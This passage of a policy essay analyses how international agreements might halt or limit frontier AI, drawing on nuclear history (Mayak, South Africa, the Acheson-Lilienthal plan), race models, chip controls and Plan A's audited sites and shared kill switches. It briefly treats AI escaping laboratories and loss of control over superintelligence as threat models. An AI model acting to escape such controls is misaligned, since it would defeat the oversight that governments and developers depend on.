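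A close race may not always be the most dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a moderately hostile laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report from an earlier version of that work that a wide gap raises the risk when hostility is high, perhaps because a desperate laggard has little to lose.

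The loser's experiments can also add to the risk, since an AI might escape from either country's laboratory. When Emery-Xu and colleagues modelled the overall risk as depending on both states' precautions, each state took fewer, because it got only part of the benefit of its own care.

### The plutonium works at Mayak

These models contain no data on accidents. The effects of the early Soviet nuclear programme are better documented, because researchers have followed its workers and people who lived nearby for decades. *Radiation Effects on Mortality from Solid Cancers* reports that the Mayak plant in the southern Urals began operating in 1948 to supply plutonium for the first Soviet bombs, while its technology was still being developed.

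Deltour, Tretyakov and colleagues (2015), in *Mortality of populations potentially exposed to ionising radiation, 1953–2010*, report that workers in the main plants received average external doses of around 200 milligrays a year or more until 1953. (A gray measures the radiation energy the body absorbs.) In recent decades the average has been at most 5 milligrays a year. Some workers' total doses reached 10 grays, which would almost certainly be fatal if received all at once. Workers also breathed in plutonium dust, most heavily between 1949 and 1958, when they had no personal breathing protection. A later study of 22,377 workers, *Risk of mortality from diseases of the circulatory system*, counts 43 who developed acute radiation sickness.

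Between 1949 and 1956, Mayak's releases of liquid radioactive waste into the Techa River exposed about 30,000 people living on its banks, according to *Eurados review of retrospective dosimetry techniques for internal exposures to ionising radiation*. Those near the plant received much of their dose from contaminated mud and soil. People further downstream took in radioactive strontium with their food and drinking water. *Radiation studies in the Southern Urals* (Rühm, Wojcik and Friedl, 2025) describes how a waste container at the site exploded in 1957 and contaminated a large area.

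The doses are clearer than the number of deaths they caused. Deltour and colleagues found that between 1998 and 2010, male workers from the main plants died at about two-thirds of the Russian rate. But the town had better living conditions than most of Russia, and people healthy enough to hold such jobs tend to live longer. Deltour and colleagues warn that studies of individual workers measure the effect of radiation better.

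Haste was probably only part of the cause of the high radiation exposures at Mayak. *Correction of confidence intervals in excess relative risk models* attributes them to inadequate knowledge of the materials. It reports that external doses were much higher than at Hanford, the American plutonium works, which was also built in a hurry. The safety of a crash programme can therefore depend greatly on who runs it. Average doses at Mayak stayed high for about four years after the first Soviet bomb test in 1949, then fell while the arms race continued.

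The Mayak plant helped Soviet leaders get their bomb, while workers and villagers bore the harm. A government has more reason to be careful if a disaster would harm its own leaders, as a loss of control over superintelligence might. Smaller AI accidents would be more like Mayak, because people outside the government would suffer most of the damage.

### Computing power and safety research that build up during a halt

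If chip factories keep working during a halt, AI could advance very suddenly afterwards. Gan models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. This period lasts 18 months at full speed without a pause. Compute doubles every six months, as before, and quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. The table applies these assumptions to a country that pauses at the start of the period and later restarts at full speed.

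| Length of pause | Growth in compute | Time for the whole stretch |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 18 months |
| 1 year | 4-fold | 11.2 months |
| 2 years | 16-fold | 6.5 months |
| 3 years | 64-fold | 3.6 months |
| 5 years | 1,024-fold | 1 month |

Gan divides the stretch in half by capability and places three-quarters of the danger in the second half. That half takes about three months without a pause but would take about 24 days after a three-year pause, leaving very little time to notice a problem, understand it and persuade a frightened government to stop.

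Safety research done during the halt counteracts the danger from shortcuts. In Gan's model, a year of this research, using 5 per cent of a country's compute, reduces the danger at every later level of capability to 36 per cent of what it would have been. Using more of the idle compute for safety would reduce it further.

Gan combines the two effects for a leading country and a follower six months behind. If both race at full speed, the chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent. A 12-month mutual pause with safety research lowers it to 27 per cent, and a 24-month pause to 7 per cent. These percentages follow from the assumptions, and nobody has measured the underlying risks. The most important input is a judgement by the AI Futures Project that a single full-speed programme has a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. When Gan starts from 25 per cent instead, the chance of catastrophe in a race falls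 from 80 to 28 per cent.

The results also depend on when the danger ends. The figures above assume that the danger from both programmes ends when the first country completes the stretch, perhaps because that country stops the other's programme. The table compares this with a case where the slower programme continues to the end.

| | Danger ends when the first country finishes | Danger ends when both finish |
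|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader alone pauses for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

Most of the benefit of a two-year pause therefore disappears if the winner can't or won't stop the loser. The follower is the main problem, because Gan assumes it learns about safety half as fast as the leader does at full speed. If it also adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the 94 per cent in the second row would fall to 47. Publishing safety research could then protect a country from its rival's mistakes.

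Gan's model probably makes long pauses look too safe. It assumes that each step up in capability carries the same risk however quickly a country takes it, before any reduction from safety research. A faster advance even lowers the risk in one respect, because the country spends fewer months with dangerous systems in use. In reality, an advance made in 24 days might be much harder to control than the same advance made over three months. The model also assumes that a country applies everything it has learned. A government that restarted in a crisis might have ten years of safety research and decide it had no time to use it.

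### Whether shared danger would stop a race

*Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, argues that governments which understood the danger would have no incentive to race, because superintelligence built with anything like present knowledge would kill everyone, including its builders. On this view, leaders would want a treaty and would help to enforce it. The page accepts that some state might gamble if it saw a 95 per cent chance of wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, and that some leaders may believe those are the odds.

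This argument is strongest against an unprovoked breakout. As before, a country's own success is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0. Suppose that continuing the halt is worth 0.7. A government would then break out only if it thought its project had more than a 70 per cent chance of success. A government that expected a 95 per cent chance of disaster would keep to the agreement.

Once the rival has started, though, continuing the halt is no longer an option. Suppose the rival's programme has a 60 per cent chance of disaster if it runs alone. If both race, they hurry, and the winner's programme has an 80 per cent chance of disaster. Each is equally likely to win. Staying out is worth 0.4 × (1 − *e*), and joining is worth 0.2 × (1 − *e*/2). The government does better by joining if *e* is above two-thirds, even though joining halves the chance of avoiding disaster, from 40 to 20 per cent.

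A less hostile government could also join the race if it trusts its own engineers. If *e* is 0.5, staying out is worth 0.2 and joining only 0.15. But joining is worth 0.3 if the government thinks its own hurried programme has a 50 per cent chance of disaster and its rival's has an 80 per cent chance. Both governments could reason this way, but at least one would be wrong.

The history of the atomic bomb gives some support to both replies. Teller's colleagues went ahead because they trusted their calculations. Albert Einstein feared Germany more than the bomb itself when he urged Roosevelt to take the weapon seriously. Emery-Xu and colleagues recall that he said in 1947 that he would have done nothing to support the bomb had he known Germany would fail to build one.

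If leaders thought disaster was almost certain whoever won the race, joining it would gain them almost nothing, and they would do better to stop the rival. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* expects a coalition of major powers to do this, by force if necessary. That is plausible against a small state, but would be much harder if the rival were the United States or China.

Shared danger therefore deters racing, but only while leaders remain very pessimistic about their own programmes. Safety research during a halt would make a race less deadly but might also make it more tempting. If each government kept its findings secret, it could easily conclude that only its own programme was safe. Sharing the findings would weaken that belief, but both governments might then decide that they could survive a race.

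## Measures that make rebuilding slower

Skipping safety work can save a government weeks, but that won't win it a race if rebuilding takes years. The parties to a deep limit could therefore give up more than the limit requires, for instance by closing chip factories as well as stopping large training runs.

### Irreversibility as a matter of degree

Arms control specialists use the term "irreversibility" for making rebuilding harder. American and Soviet negotiators developed the idea late in the Cold War, in their procedures for destroying missiles and bombers (Mayhew, Sokov and Bernstein, *The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament*, 2025). Taken literally, the term is too strong, because a state that accepts the costs can always rebuild. *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament* (Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, 2011), a study for the Swiss government, therefore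 treats irreversibility as a matter of degree, based on how costly and difficult it would be to rearm.

A state that only takes its warheads apart is near the bottom of the scale, while one that has also disposed of all its weapons-usable material and closed the plants that could make more is near the top. North Korea's "disablement" of its Yongbyon nuclear site in the 2000s was fairly low on the scale because it was meant to delay a restart by only about a year.

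A step in rebuilding can be slow, expensive or visible without being all three. Retraining a deleted AI model might be very expensive and still be hard to detect among other computing, whereas outsiders would probably notice a new chip factory years before it opened. For a government worried about a surprise, visibility may matter more than cost.

Mayhew and colleagues warn that the measures hardest to reverse also tend to cost the most and need the most intrusive inspection. Governments would have to keep up that inspection for as long as they wanted the weapons gone. Participants at a British Pugwash meeting on irreversibility accepted that resilience might be a more realistic aim than absolute irreversibility. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, a later study of how to dismantle weapons complexes, says detailed thinking about irreversibility has been limited.

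The order of disarmament steps also affects how quickly a state can rebuild. Cliff and colleagues imagine a state that gives up its last warhead and a year later gets a new leader who wants the weapons back. If the state had left closing its enrichment plants until last, the plants would probably still be there. Cliff and colleagues recommend closing them while the warheads are still being dismantled.

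### South Africa, and skills that can be lost

South Africa is the only country to have built nuclear weapons itself and given them all up. It had six finished bombs when President F. W. de Klerk's government decided to end the programme. Workers secretly dismantled them around 1990 and destroyed the design documents, and de Klerk made this public in 1993. International inspectors then checked the programme's history, and Cliff and colleagues note that they verified the arsenal had been destroyed as declared.

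South Africa kept the highly enriched uranium from its bombs, under inspection. The bombs had a simple design, so a later government could probably have used that uranium to rebuild a few much faster than South Africa built the first ones. The country has stayed disarmed mainly because the government that wanted the bombs, and the threats it feared, are gone. Destroying the documents made rebuilding harder, but it also removed evidence inspectors could have used.

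The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in "Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons" (1995) that a bomb programme needs more than documents. They used interviews with weapons designers to show that much of the work depends on judgement that people learn from experienced colleagues and never fully write down. If designers stopped working and trained no successors, that judgement would be lost when they died. A later programme would have to reinvent some of it, so in a limited sense the world could uninvent the bomb.

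The British programme gives some support to the idea that lost skill slows rebuilding. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos during the war, yet after Britain decided in 1947 to build a bomb, it took more than five years to test one, longer than the original American project. Money and materials were also short, so lost skill can't explain all of the delay. George Perkovich and James Acton, whom Cliff and colleagues cite, note that weapons laboratories already worry about losing expertise and struggle to recruit. They doubt that a disarming world could keep virtual arsenals properly staffed for long.

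Under a ban, AI skills would probably fade more slowly than bomb-design skills, because AI engineers could still train small models, while bomb designers couldn't test bombs.

### What each AI measure would delay

| Measure | What it delays | How inspectors could check it | What would undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroying chips | large training runs | watch the destruction and compare serial numbers with a register | hidden chips or new production |
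| Closing or limiting chip factories | replacing chips or adding more | visit the plants and track their main machines | idle machines or an outside supplier |
| Deleting weights | using the old models | no reliable method | one hidden copy |
| Restricting research and publication | cheaper training and better models | interviews, auditors and checks of training code | secret work or a leaked discovery |
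| Moving researchers to other work | running a large project well | interviews and employment records | rehiring them, or AI that can replace them |

The MIRI draft keeps most chips in service but sets rules for destroying the rest. Owners could destroy chips only under supervision, and a broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction. Otherwise a state could report 10,000 chips as scrap and move them to a warehouse.

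Destroying chips achieves little while factories keep making them. Nvidia is expected to produce about 23 million H100 equivalents in 2026, a rate that would replace 200,000 chips in just over three days. Chips already in civilian use pose a similar problem. A US National Academy of Sciences study recommended making plutonium from dismantled bombs about as hard to use as the plutonium in spent reactor fuel. Cliff and colleagues explain that going further would have added little security, because the spent fuel contained much more plutonium. By the same reasoning, there is little point in destroying the chips that once trained frontier models if millions of similar ones are still serving customers.

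Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the Executive Council could cap yearly chip production at enough to replace old chips and allow modest growth. A cap would limit the stock of chips but leave the chipmaking machines in place. A factory held to a tenth of its capacity could increase its output tenfold after its government left the treaty, although the first extra chips would take months to finish. Dismantling the machines would delay rebuilding much longer, since a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the ones that print the finest circuits. But similar production lines make chips for phones, so closing them would hurt many people who have nothing to do with AI.

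The draft also restricts sales of chipmaking equipment more tightly than sales of chips. Members could normally buy chips from one another, but both the United States and China would have to approve each transfer of equipment. Scher and colleagues reason that an AI chip is useful for a few years, while a factory could supply a country with chips long after that country had left the treaty.

The draft doesn't require anyone to delete weights, and nobody could prove that they had done so.

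Restrictions on research would delay a state that wanted to go beyond the old frontier. The draft bans certain research and also forbids members to fund, teach or publish it. Anyone planning a training run above 10^22 FLOP would have to show inspectors the code and data and use only methods from an approved list. An unfamiliar method would be a sign that somebody had done forbidden research. This check wouldn't catch a laboratory that kept its discovery for a secret run. The publication ban might even help such a laboratory, because its rivals would be less likely to make the same discovery.

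American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, monitor where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organizations. Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, set up in 1994 to give former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. One laboratory head guessed that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large computing budget.

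### More warning, or a longer monopoly

Slower rebuilding gives other countries more time to stop a violator that has to start from nothing. But if the violator has kept a hidden remnant, such as a cluster of chips or a stored model, slower rebuilding means the other countries need longer to catch up.

Suppose the honest parties could rebuild in 2 months if they had kept their chips, or 13 months if they had destroyed them, which is close to the earlier estimates. A violator with no remnant needs as long as the honest parties, while one with a remnant needs a month. In every case, the violator's rival notices after one month and starts rebuilding.

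| | No hidden remnant | Hidden remnant |
|---|---|---|
| Fast honest rebuilding (2 months) | 1 month of warning, then the violator leads for 1 month | no warning, and the violator leads for 2 months |
| Slow honest rebuilding (13 months) | 12 months of warning, then the violator leads for 1 month | no warning, and the violator leads for 13 months |

Slowing everyone down adds 11 months of warning if there is no remnant, and 11 months of monopoly if there is one. If a month of monopoly does *k* times as much harm as a month of warning does good, slower rebuilding is worthwhile when

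chance of a hidden remnant < 1 / (1 + *k*)

When the two matter equally, the parties should accept slower rebuilding if they think a remnant is less than 50 per cent likely. If a month of monopoly matters nine times as much, they should accept slower rebuilding only if they think a remnant is less than 10 per cent likely. It also weakens the threat to rebuild in reply, because a violator with a remnant could expect a 13-month monopoly.

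The chance of a hidden remnant may depend on how much capacity the parties keep openly. Cliff and colleagues quote the National Academy of Sciences on both sides of this question. If states may keep the ability to rebuild, they have less reason to hide a few weapons as insurance. But permitted work would also help a secret programme and make it harder to detect. This second effect seems more important for AI chips.

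Some measures would slow everyone, including a violator with a hidden cluster. If no factory is making AI chips, the cluster can't grow and its owner can't replace chips that fail. Research limits, if they work, keep the cluster from becoming more useful each year. Destroying declared chips and deleting declared weights would mainly slow the parties that comply. Limits on factories and research therefore seem like the better place to start, and destroying most of the chips makes sense only once governments are fairly confident that nobody has hidden many.

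### Agreements that are meant to end

Most supporters of a deep limit on AI want frontier development to resume once it is safe, whereas most nuclear disarmers want the weapons gone for good. Supporters of an AI limit therefore have a reason not to make restarting too hard. An agreement expected to last five years shouldn't require dismantling factories that would take ten years to rebuild. Governments may also be more willing to sign an agreement they can undo, which Cliff and colleagues give as a reason to keep even nuclear disarmament reversible.

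The MIRI draft has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting its restrictions once researchers have spent years successfully solving alignment problems (problems in getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend) and agree that their methods would work on superintelligence.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examines how such an agreement might end. Finke surveys eight arms control and environmental treaties and finds that none sets conditions under which it would have served its purpose and lapse. Their exit terms mostly cover a state that wants to leave early.

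Finke compares possible conditions for relaxing a limit on training compute. A fixed date is easy to verify and has plenty of precedent, but reaching it is little evidence that the danger has passed. A long period without serious AI accidents is also fairly easy to check. But accidents with today's models are weak evidence about stronger ones, and someone who wanted the limits to continue could cause one on purpose. Progress in safety research and in society's readiness for advanced AI would be the best guide to the danger, but it is among the hardest conditions to define. A council of experts could judge it, but governments might not accept the council's view of which risks matter.

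Finke recommends a five-year agreement that sets up an organization to propose the conditions. If the parties couldn't agree on them within the five years, they could extend the limits by two years or end them. A government that wants to restart might therefore only have to refuse an extension, whereas the MIRI draft lets a government that wants to keep the limits block their removal.

### Whether a known end date starts a race

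Finke warns that developers who expected an agreement to expire could spend its last years preparing. The parties might then have to restrict the preparations too, and those restrictions would be harder to enforce.

The naval treaties between the world wars suggest that the warning is justified. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was to last at least until the end of 1936, and ending it required two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934. Britain laid down two new battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the limits lapsed, so its designers must have started work well before then. But a battleship took years to build and everyone could see it, so nobody had to launch a surprise attack to avoid falling behind.

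A government also has less to lose by cheating as the end date approaches. Suppose each remaining year of the agreement is worth 1 to a government and a secret head start is worth 0.5 if undetected. Inspectors have a 50 per cent chance of catching it, and if they do, the agreement ends at once. Cheating is worthwhile only in the last six months. If the government thinks there is more than a 25 per cent chance of a two-year extension, which it would also lose if caught, cheating is never worthwhile. An agreement that might be extended is therefore safer than one that everybody expects to end on schedule.

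This assumes that a head start of a few months is as valuable as a longer one. In Gan's model of a fixed pause, described earlier, a follower that starts cheating late has too little time to overtake the leader before the leader restarts on schedule. The temptation to cheat near the end of a pause is therefore strongest when the countries are already nearly level.

Raising the limit in steps would reduce the reward for being ready first. Suppose the parties raised the training ceiling from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP. With the cluster sizes used earlier, Colossus 2 could finish a run of that size in about five hours and Horinger in three days, and then both countries would have to stop. If all limits ended at once and both tried a run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP, China would finish more than three and a half years after the United States. Gradual increases, which Finke also expects, would give inspectors a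 chance to study each new generation of models before allowing the next.

### Leaving early

Finke would let a state withdraw with four months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its interests. He bases the figure on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement gets enough chips for a frontier run and starts building a data centre. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so members could leave in time to stay ahead. If no outsider could build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

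A notice period slows a state that leaves honestly and gives everyone the same warning. In the earlier example, a state has its chips, has deleted its weights and needs 116 days to rebuild. During the four months of notice, it could reconnect its chips but not start training, so it would have its old model back after about 222 days. A rival that gave notice a week later would be only a week behind if it could rebuild at the same speed.

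The twelve months in the MIRI draft have a different purpose, since the departing state must use them to give up its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. Other countries could still attack it later if it tried to build superintelligence. The clause is therefore useful mainly to a state that wants to leave for some reason other than rebuilding. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons despite sanctions.

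Finke points out that a government with no acceptable legal way out may cheat. But an easy exit lets any party restart the race lawfully. Ideally, a limit would be slow for one country to reverse alone but quick for all to reverse together. Scher and colleagues mention chips with locks that, much like those in Plan A, would stop the chips from working unless several governments kept renewing their licences. If one country left, the others could refuse to renew its licences, and if all agreed to restart, they could issue new ones the same day. Older chips without the locks would work without a licence, and a determined state might learn to remove the locks from newer ones. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that secure versions would take two to five years to develop.

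## International custody of the facilities

A country only partly controls a chip it houses if the chip needs licence renewals from several governments to keep working. A 1946 American plan would have gone much further with nuclear plants by taking the dangerous ones away from national governments altogether.

### The Acheson-Lilienthal Report

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State asked a committee under Dean Acheson to work out how the world might control atomic energy. The committee gave most of the work to five consultants, led by David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) set out their plan and soon became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

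The consultants first looked for an inspection system that would make a ban on atomic weapons safe. They explain in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that they gave this up because inspection could not be the main safeguard while nations ran their own atomic industries. Acheson's committee agreed that an agency with only police powers offered little hope. One practical reason was that good physicists and engineers would rather do research and run reactors than spend their careers inspecting other people's work.

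The Acheson-Lilienthal report of 1946 proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The Authority would own the raw materials, the plants that could make bomb material and the stockpiles. Governments and companies would keep the safer work, such as small research reactors and power stations whose fuel had been "denatured", or made hard to use in a bomb. This division would simplify inspection, because only the Authority could run a plant that makes bomb material, and anyone else's would be a violation whatever its stated purpose. The MIRI draft's 16-chip limit works similarly.

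The plan depended on where the Authority put its plants. In 1946 the important plants were all in the United States, so other countries had to trust American intentions or build their own in secret. The Authority would therefore build similar plants elsewhere until no country's share of them gave it an advantage.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* relied mainly on spreading these plants among nations to protect them. A country that seized the plants and materials on its soil would gain no lead, because other nations would have similar ones on theirs. This is an early form of weaponless deterrence. The consultants thought a United Nations force might be worth having as a guard, but against the army of the surrounding country it could be "little more than a token". The Authority would also keep stocks small and dilute them where it could. The consultants estimated that a country would then need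 a year or more after a seizure to make enough weapons to influence a war.

They also thought it very important that the public could understand the alarm. A dispute about missing kilograms can go on for months, but everyone knows what it means when soldiers occupy an international plant.

Part of this was too hopeful. Uranium is fairly easy to dilute, and reversing the process takes another large plant, but nobody has found an equally good way to spoil plutonium for bombs.

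### What Baruch changed, and why the plan failed

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman chose as his negotiator, presented the American proposal to the United Nations in June 1946. He kept the Authority but added punishment for violators, and he insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto that punishment. His plan therefore depended on a Council vote, unlike the consultants' plan, which relied on a balance that needed none. Even if the Council voted to punish a great power, other countries would still have to fight that power to enforce the decision.

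The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted a different order, in which governments would ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones before negotiating about control. He also wanted to keep the veto. The Soviet Union had reason to worry about the American order. Acheson's committee had noted that the United States needn't stop making bombs when the Authority opened. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* also reassured Americans that if the plan broke down during the transition, the existing plants would still be in the United States, which would leave it "in a favorable position". The State Department published the report, so Soviet officials could read this.

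At the end of 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American proposal by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Soviet opposition then blocked it in the Security Council.

A gentler version would probably have failed too. The Soviet Union was already working on a bomb, and the Authority's first job was to find and control the world's uranium, which would have meant foreign geologists travelling around Soviet territory. The episode suggests that a country that is behind will look closely at what happens if the plan collapses halfway. It is poor evidence about whether the balance would have held, because nobody built the balanced plants.

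### What custody does to a race

Suppose two countries host identical plants, and each would need 12 months after a seizure to make a useful number of bombs. If one seizes its plant and the other takes a month to decide to do the same, the first will be the only one with bombs for one month. If the first had instead built a secret plant that the other discovered after six months, and the decision again took a month, it would be the only one with bombs for seven months. Custody removes most of the delay in detection, because the expelled staff can report the seizure right away, but it doesn't make governments decide any faster.

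Custody also shortens the race. In 1946 the Soviet Union had no large plant for making bomb material, and under the plan it would have had one on its own territory. The plan would also have spread knowledge. Acheson's committee estimated that the scientific information needed just to discuss it might shorten a capable country's five-year bomb programme by as much as a year. Custody therefore greatly improves the slower country's schedule, in Schelling's sense of how many weapons it could make by what date. The faster country loses its advantage, and both have less time to talk.

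Neither the balance nor the guards would have stopped secret plants from operating elsewhere. The Authority would still have had to search for them, which is why it was to take control of uranium first.

### Seizing an AI facility

Supporters of AI limits have suggested several ways to put facilities under outside control. The table shows what a government would get under each one if it sent in troops or told the foreigners to leave.

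| Arrangement | What the seizer has on the first day | What it still lacks | What others see and can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored data centres (MIRI draft) | its own chips, staff and permitted models, with nobody watching | fast links between chips, if inspectors had restricted them, and any new model | inspectors leave; others can restart on their own sites |
| Audited sites at home (Plan A, during the pause) | chips already running AI at the level of top experts | very little, unless a remote shut-off works | monitoring stops; a rival can shut off the chips or race |
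| A joint international laboratory | the laboratory's chips and its best model | the foreign staff | staff are expelled; others can continue only if they have copies and chips |
| A rival's chips in a third country | buildings, power and any chips that survive | permission codes for the chips | the owner knows at once and can disable or destroy them |

By the standard of 1946, the MIRI draft provides for inspection rather than custody, because the owners keep their chips. A host country that broke the agreement would not have to seize the chips, only end the inspections. It would gain little on the first day, since it could already run its old models legally, and training a better one could take months or years.

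Rivals would know about the expulsion immediately and could start similar runs, but only if they had similar sites, which they don't at present. According to the Carnegie Endowment, almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025. A host with more sites gains more from seizing them, so monitoring the chips where they are now would leave the United States with most of the benefit of breaking the agreement.

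### What balanced siting would cost

The 1946 remedy was to move the plants. Applying this to AI chips would mean moving some from the United States, which has about 12.3 million H100 equivalents by the earlier estimates, to China, which has 1.7 million. Equal shares would require moving 5.3 million, worth about $165 billion at 2025 prices. If each country then used half its chips for a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, both would need about four days. The American lead of two weeks would disappear, mostly because China would be four times as fast as before.

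No American government is likely to agree to move AI chips to China after years of restricting their sale there. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead as one of the drawbacks of even their own draft, which moves no chips to China. Destroying the surplus chips would also create a balance and would leave fewer to seize.

Spreading the chips among more hosts could help, because the others might respond to a seizure together. Suppose five countries each host 200,000 H100s under an international authority. A country that seized its share would need 72 days for the same run. If the other four could combine their chips, they would need only 18 days, so they could spend 54 days arguing and still finish at the same time. If they couldn't, each would also need 72 days and would finish behind the violator by however long they had argued. The second case seems more realistic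 for now. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that the largest decentralized training run so far reached only about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale. Large data centres with good connections should do better, but the four governments would also have to agree on what to train. Adding hosts also increases the number of governments that might one day decide to seize a site.

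### Audited sites and locked doors

Plan A calls its audited data centres "whitesites". According to Astral Codex Ten, their monitoring equipment would take a year or two to develop. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* gives the plan's cost estimate as a few billion dollars at first, then 0.1 to 1 per cent of the price of each new data centre.

Network links at these sites would be so slow that copying the weights out would take decades, and guards would search everyone for storage drives. These measures could stop a spy or an AI trying to escape, but not the host government, which could move the guards aside and use the weights on site.

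By the mid-2030s a whitesite would contain an enormous workforce of expert AIs, so seizing one would be much more dangerous than under the MIRI draft. The plan is meant to ensure that others have something comparable. Companies publish their methods, and the forecast is that about ten companies in three to six countries will have at least a quarter as much compute as the leader. This is balanced siting of a sort, although a company with a quarter of the leader's compute would be far from equal in a sprint.

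### Chips in someone else's country

*five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, a post by one of the plan's writers, explains why Plan A would put new American data centres in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada. An owner couldn't hope to defend chips right next to its rival, so it would destroy them as it left. If the sites were farther from the rival, the two countries might fight over them, one might keep its own, or both might leave the chips intact.

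Suppose China seized an American site in Mongolia with a million H100s and the Americans destroyed 95 per cent of them in time. The remaining 50,000 would need about 290 days for a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, if China could get them working at all. China would have gained little in return for ending the agreement. The United States would also have lost the site, but it could not have kept it anyway.

The scheme is less convincing when the United States is the one cheating. The American managers would then want to keep the chips running, and China would have to act against them. Troops might have to fight their way in, or the United States might get there first and remove some of the chips.

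After a breakdown, both countries would fall back on their stockpiles of chips, and hidden chips would matter again. The post estimates that a competent Chinese covert project could divert about 0.5 per cent of the world's computing power. Suppose the world's stock before the deal is 100 units, with 80 in the United States and 8 in China, as in the plan. If the stock grows a hundredfold, 0.5 per cent of it is 50 units. Even if the stockpiles matched the old holdings in full, China would have 58 units rather than 8, against America's 80. New chips are easier to track from the factory than old ones are to find, so the hidden amount would probably be smaller. The post acknowledges that auditors have to account for a larger percentage of chips as the total grows.

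One of the plan's writers estimates about a 50 per cent chance that an international slowdown breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years. If that estimate is right, the fallback would matter quite often.

### The shared switch

Plan A's remote shut-off would let the United States and China halt each other's chips. This seems to solve the seizure problem without moving anything, because a government that seized a data centre would have chips that its rival could turn off. According to Astral Codex Ten, cruder kill switches might be needed until the technology is ready.

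But the rival could also turn them off when nobody had seized anything. In the Plan A scenario, only 8 per cent of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37, so halting the AIs would halt most of the economy. A government could threaten this in a dispute over trade or Taiwan. The threat is weaker if the victim can do the same, but then each government has a strong reason to find a secret way around its rival's switch. The first to succeed could turn off the other's chips and keep its own running, which would restore the advantage of moving first. An inspector might have trouble finding the workaround, because it could be a few lines of code.

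The same dependence makes an honest government slow to use the switch. If an auditor reports something odd at one site, the two governments need a rule for who may halt which operations, and for how long. A critic of the AI Futures Project plan complains that the deal has no actual decision procedures. A shut-off would be less frightening to use if it covered only the suspicious site, rather than a whole country, and ended automatically after a few days unless both governments extended it.

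### A joint laboratory

A joint international laboratory would be the closest AI equivalent of the Atomic Development Authority, because it would both own and do the dangerous work. Scher and colleagues mention such proposals but reject them because nobody, including an international body, yet knows how to align superintelligence. A laboratory that kept to safety research below an agreed ceiling would partly meet that objection.

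A single site would work very badly in a crisis, because the host would get the most capable model in the world on the first day, while the other members would get back only their staff, and only if the host let them leave. This problem is easier to fix than it was for nuclear plants because a model can be copied. The laboratory could store its weights in every member country at almost no cost, so that a seizure gave nobody a monopoly on the model. It could also encrypt the copies and divide the key so that, say, three of five governments had to agree before anyone could read them.

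This protects the stored copies of the weights much better than the running copy. Chips have to decrypt the weights to use them, and a government with its own engineers in the building might extract them at that point. The other members would also need their own chips to run the weights. The hardware would therefore still need balanced siting, with all the costs of moving it.

### Easy targets and powerful custodians

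Under the MIRI draft, the ease of attacking a few known sites is a defect, because a country that lost them could no longer respond to a violation. Plan A treats it as an advantage, so the parties to an agreement would have to choose between the two views. Sites that can survive an attack support a threat to rebuild. Vulnerable sites make the race slower for everyone, provided that both sides lose theirs. International staff might discourage an attack on either kind of site, since it would kill the attacker's own citizens, but they could also become hostages.

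Custody also gives the custodian power. The 1946 consultants saw this and wanted the Authority to own as little as security allowed, with a UN body overseeing it much as congressional committees oversee American agencies. They expected trouble drawing the line between dangerous and safe work, and moving it as knowledge changed. For AI, that line would move whenever better algorithms made smaller clusters more capable, and each move would bring more of the ordinary economy under the custodian's control.

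The directors of a joint laboratory would control the world's best AI, so a government could take control of it by capturing the board, without sending troops. Scher and colleagues concede that even their inspection system creates some openings for authoritarian abuse, though they think it creates fewer than the present course does. Plan A avoids a single global regulator for this reason and leaves each country to regulate its own companies. Friedman objects that letting outsiders see what a company does gives nobody the legal authority or the means to make it stop. But if an authority were strong enough to do that, governments would have a reason to seize it too.
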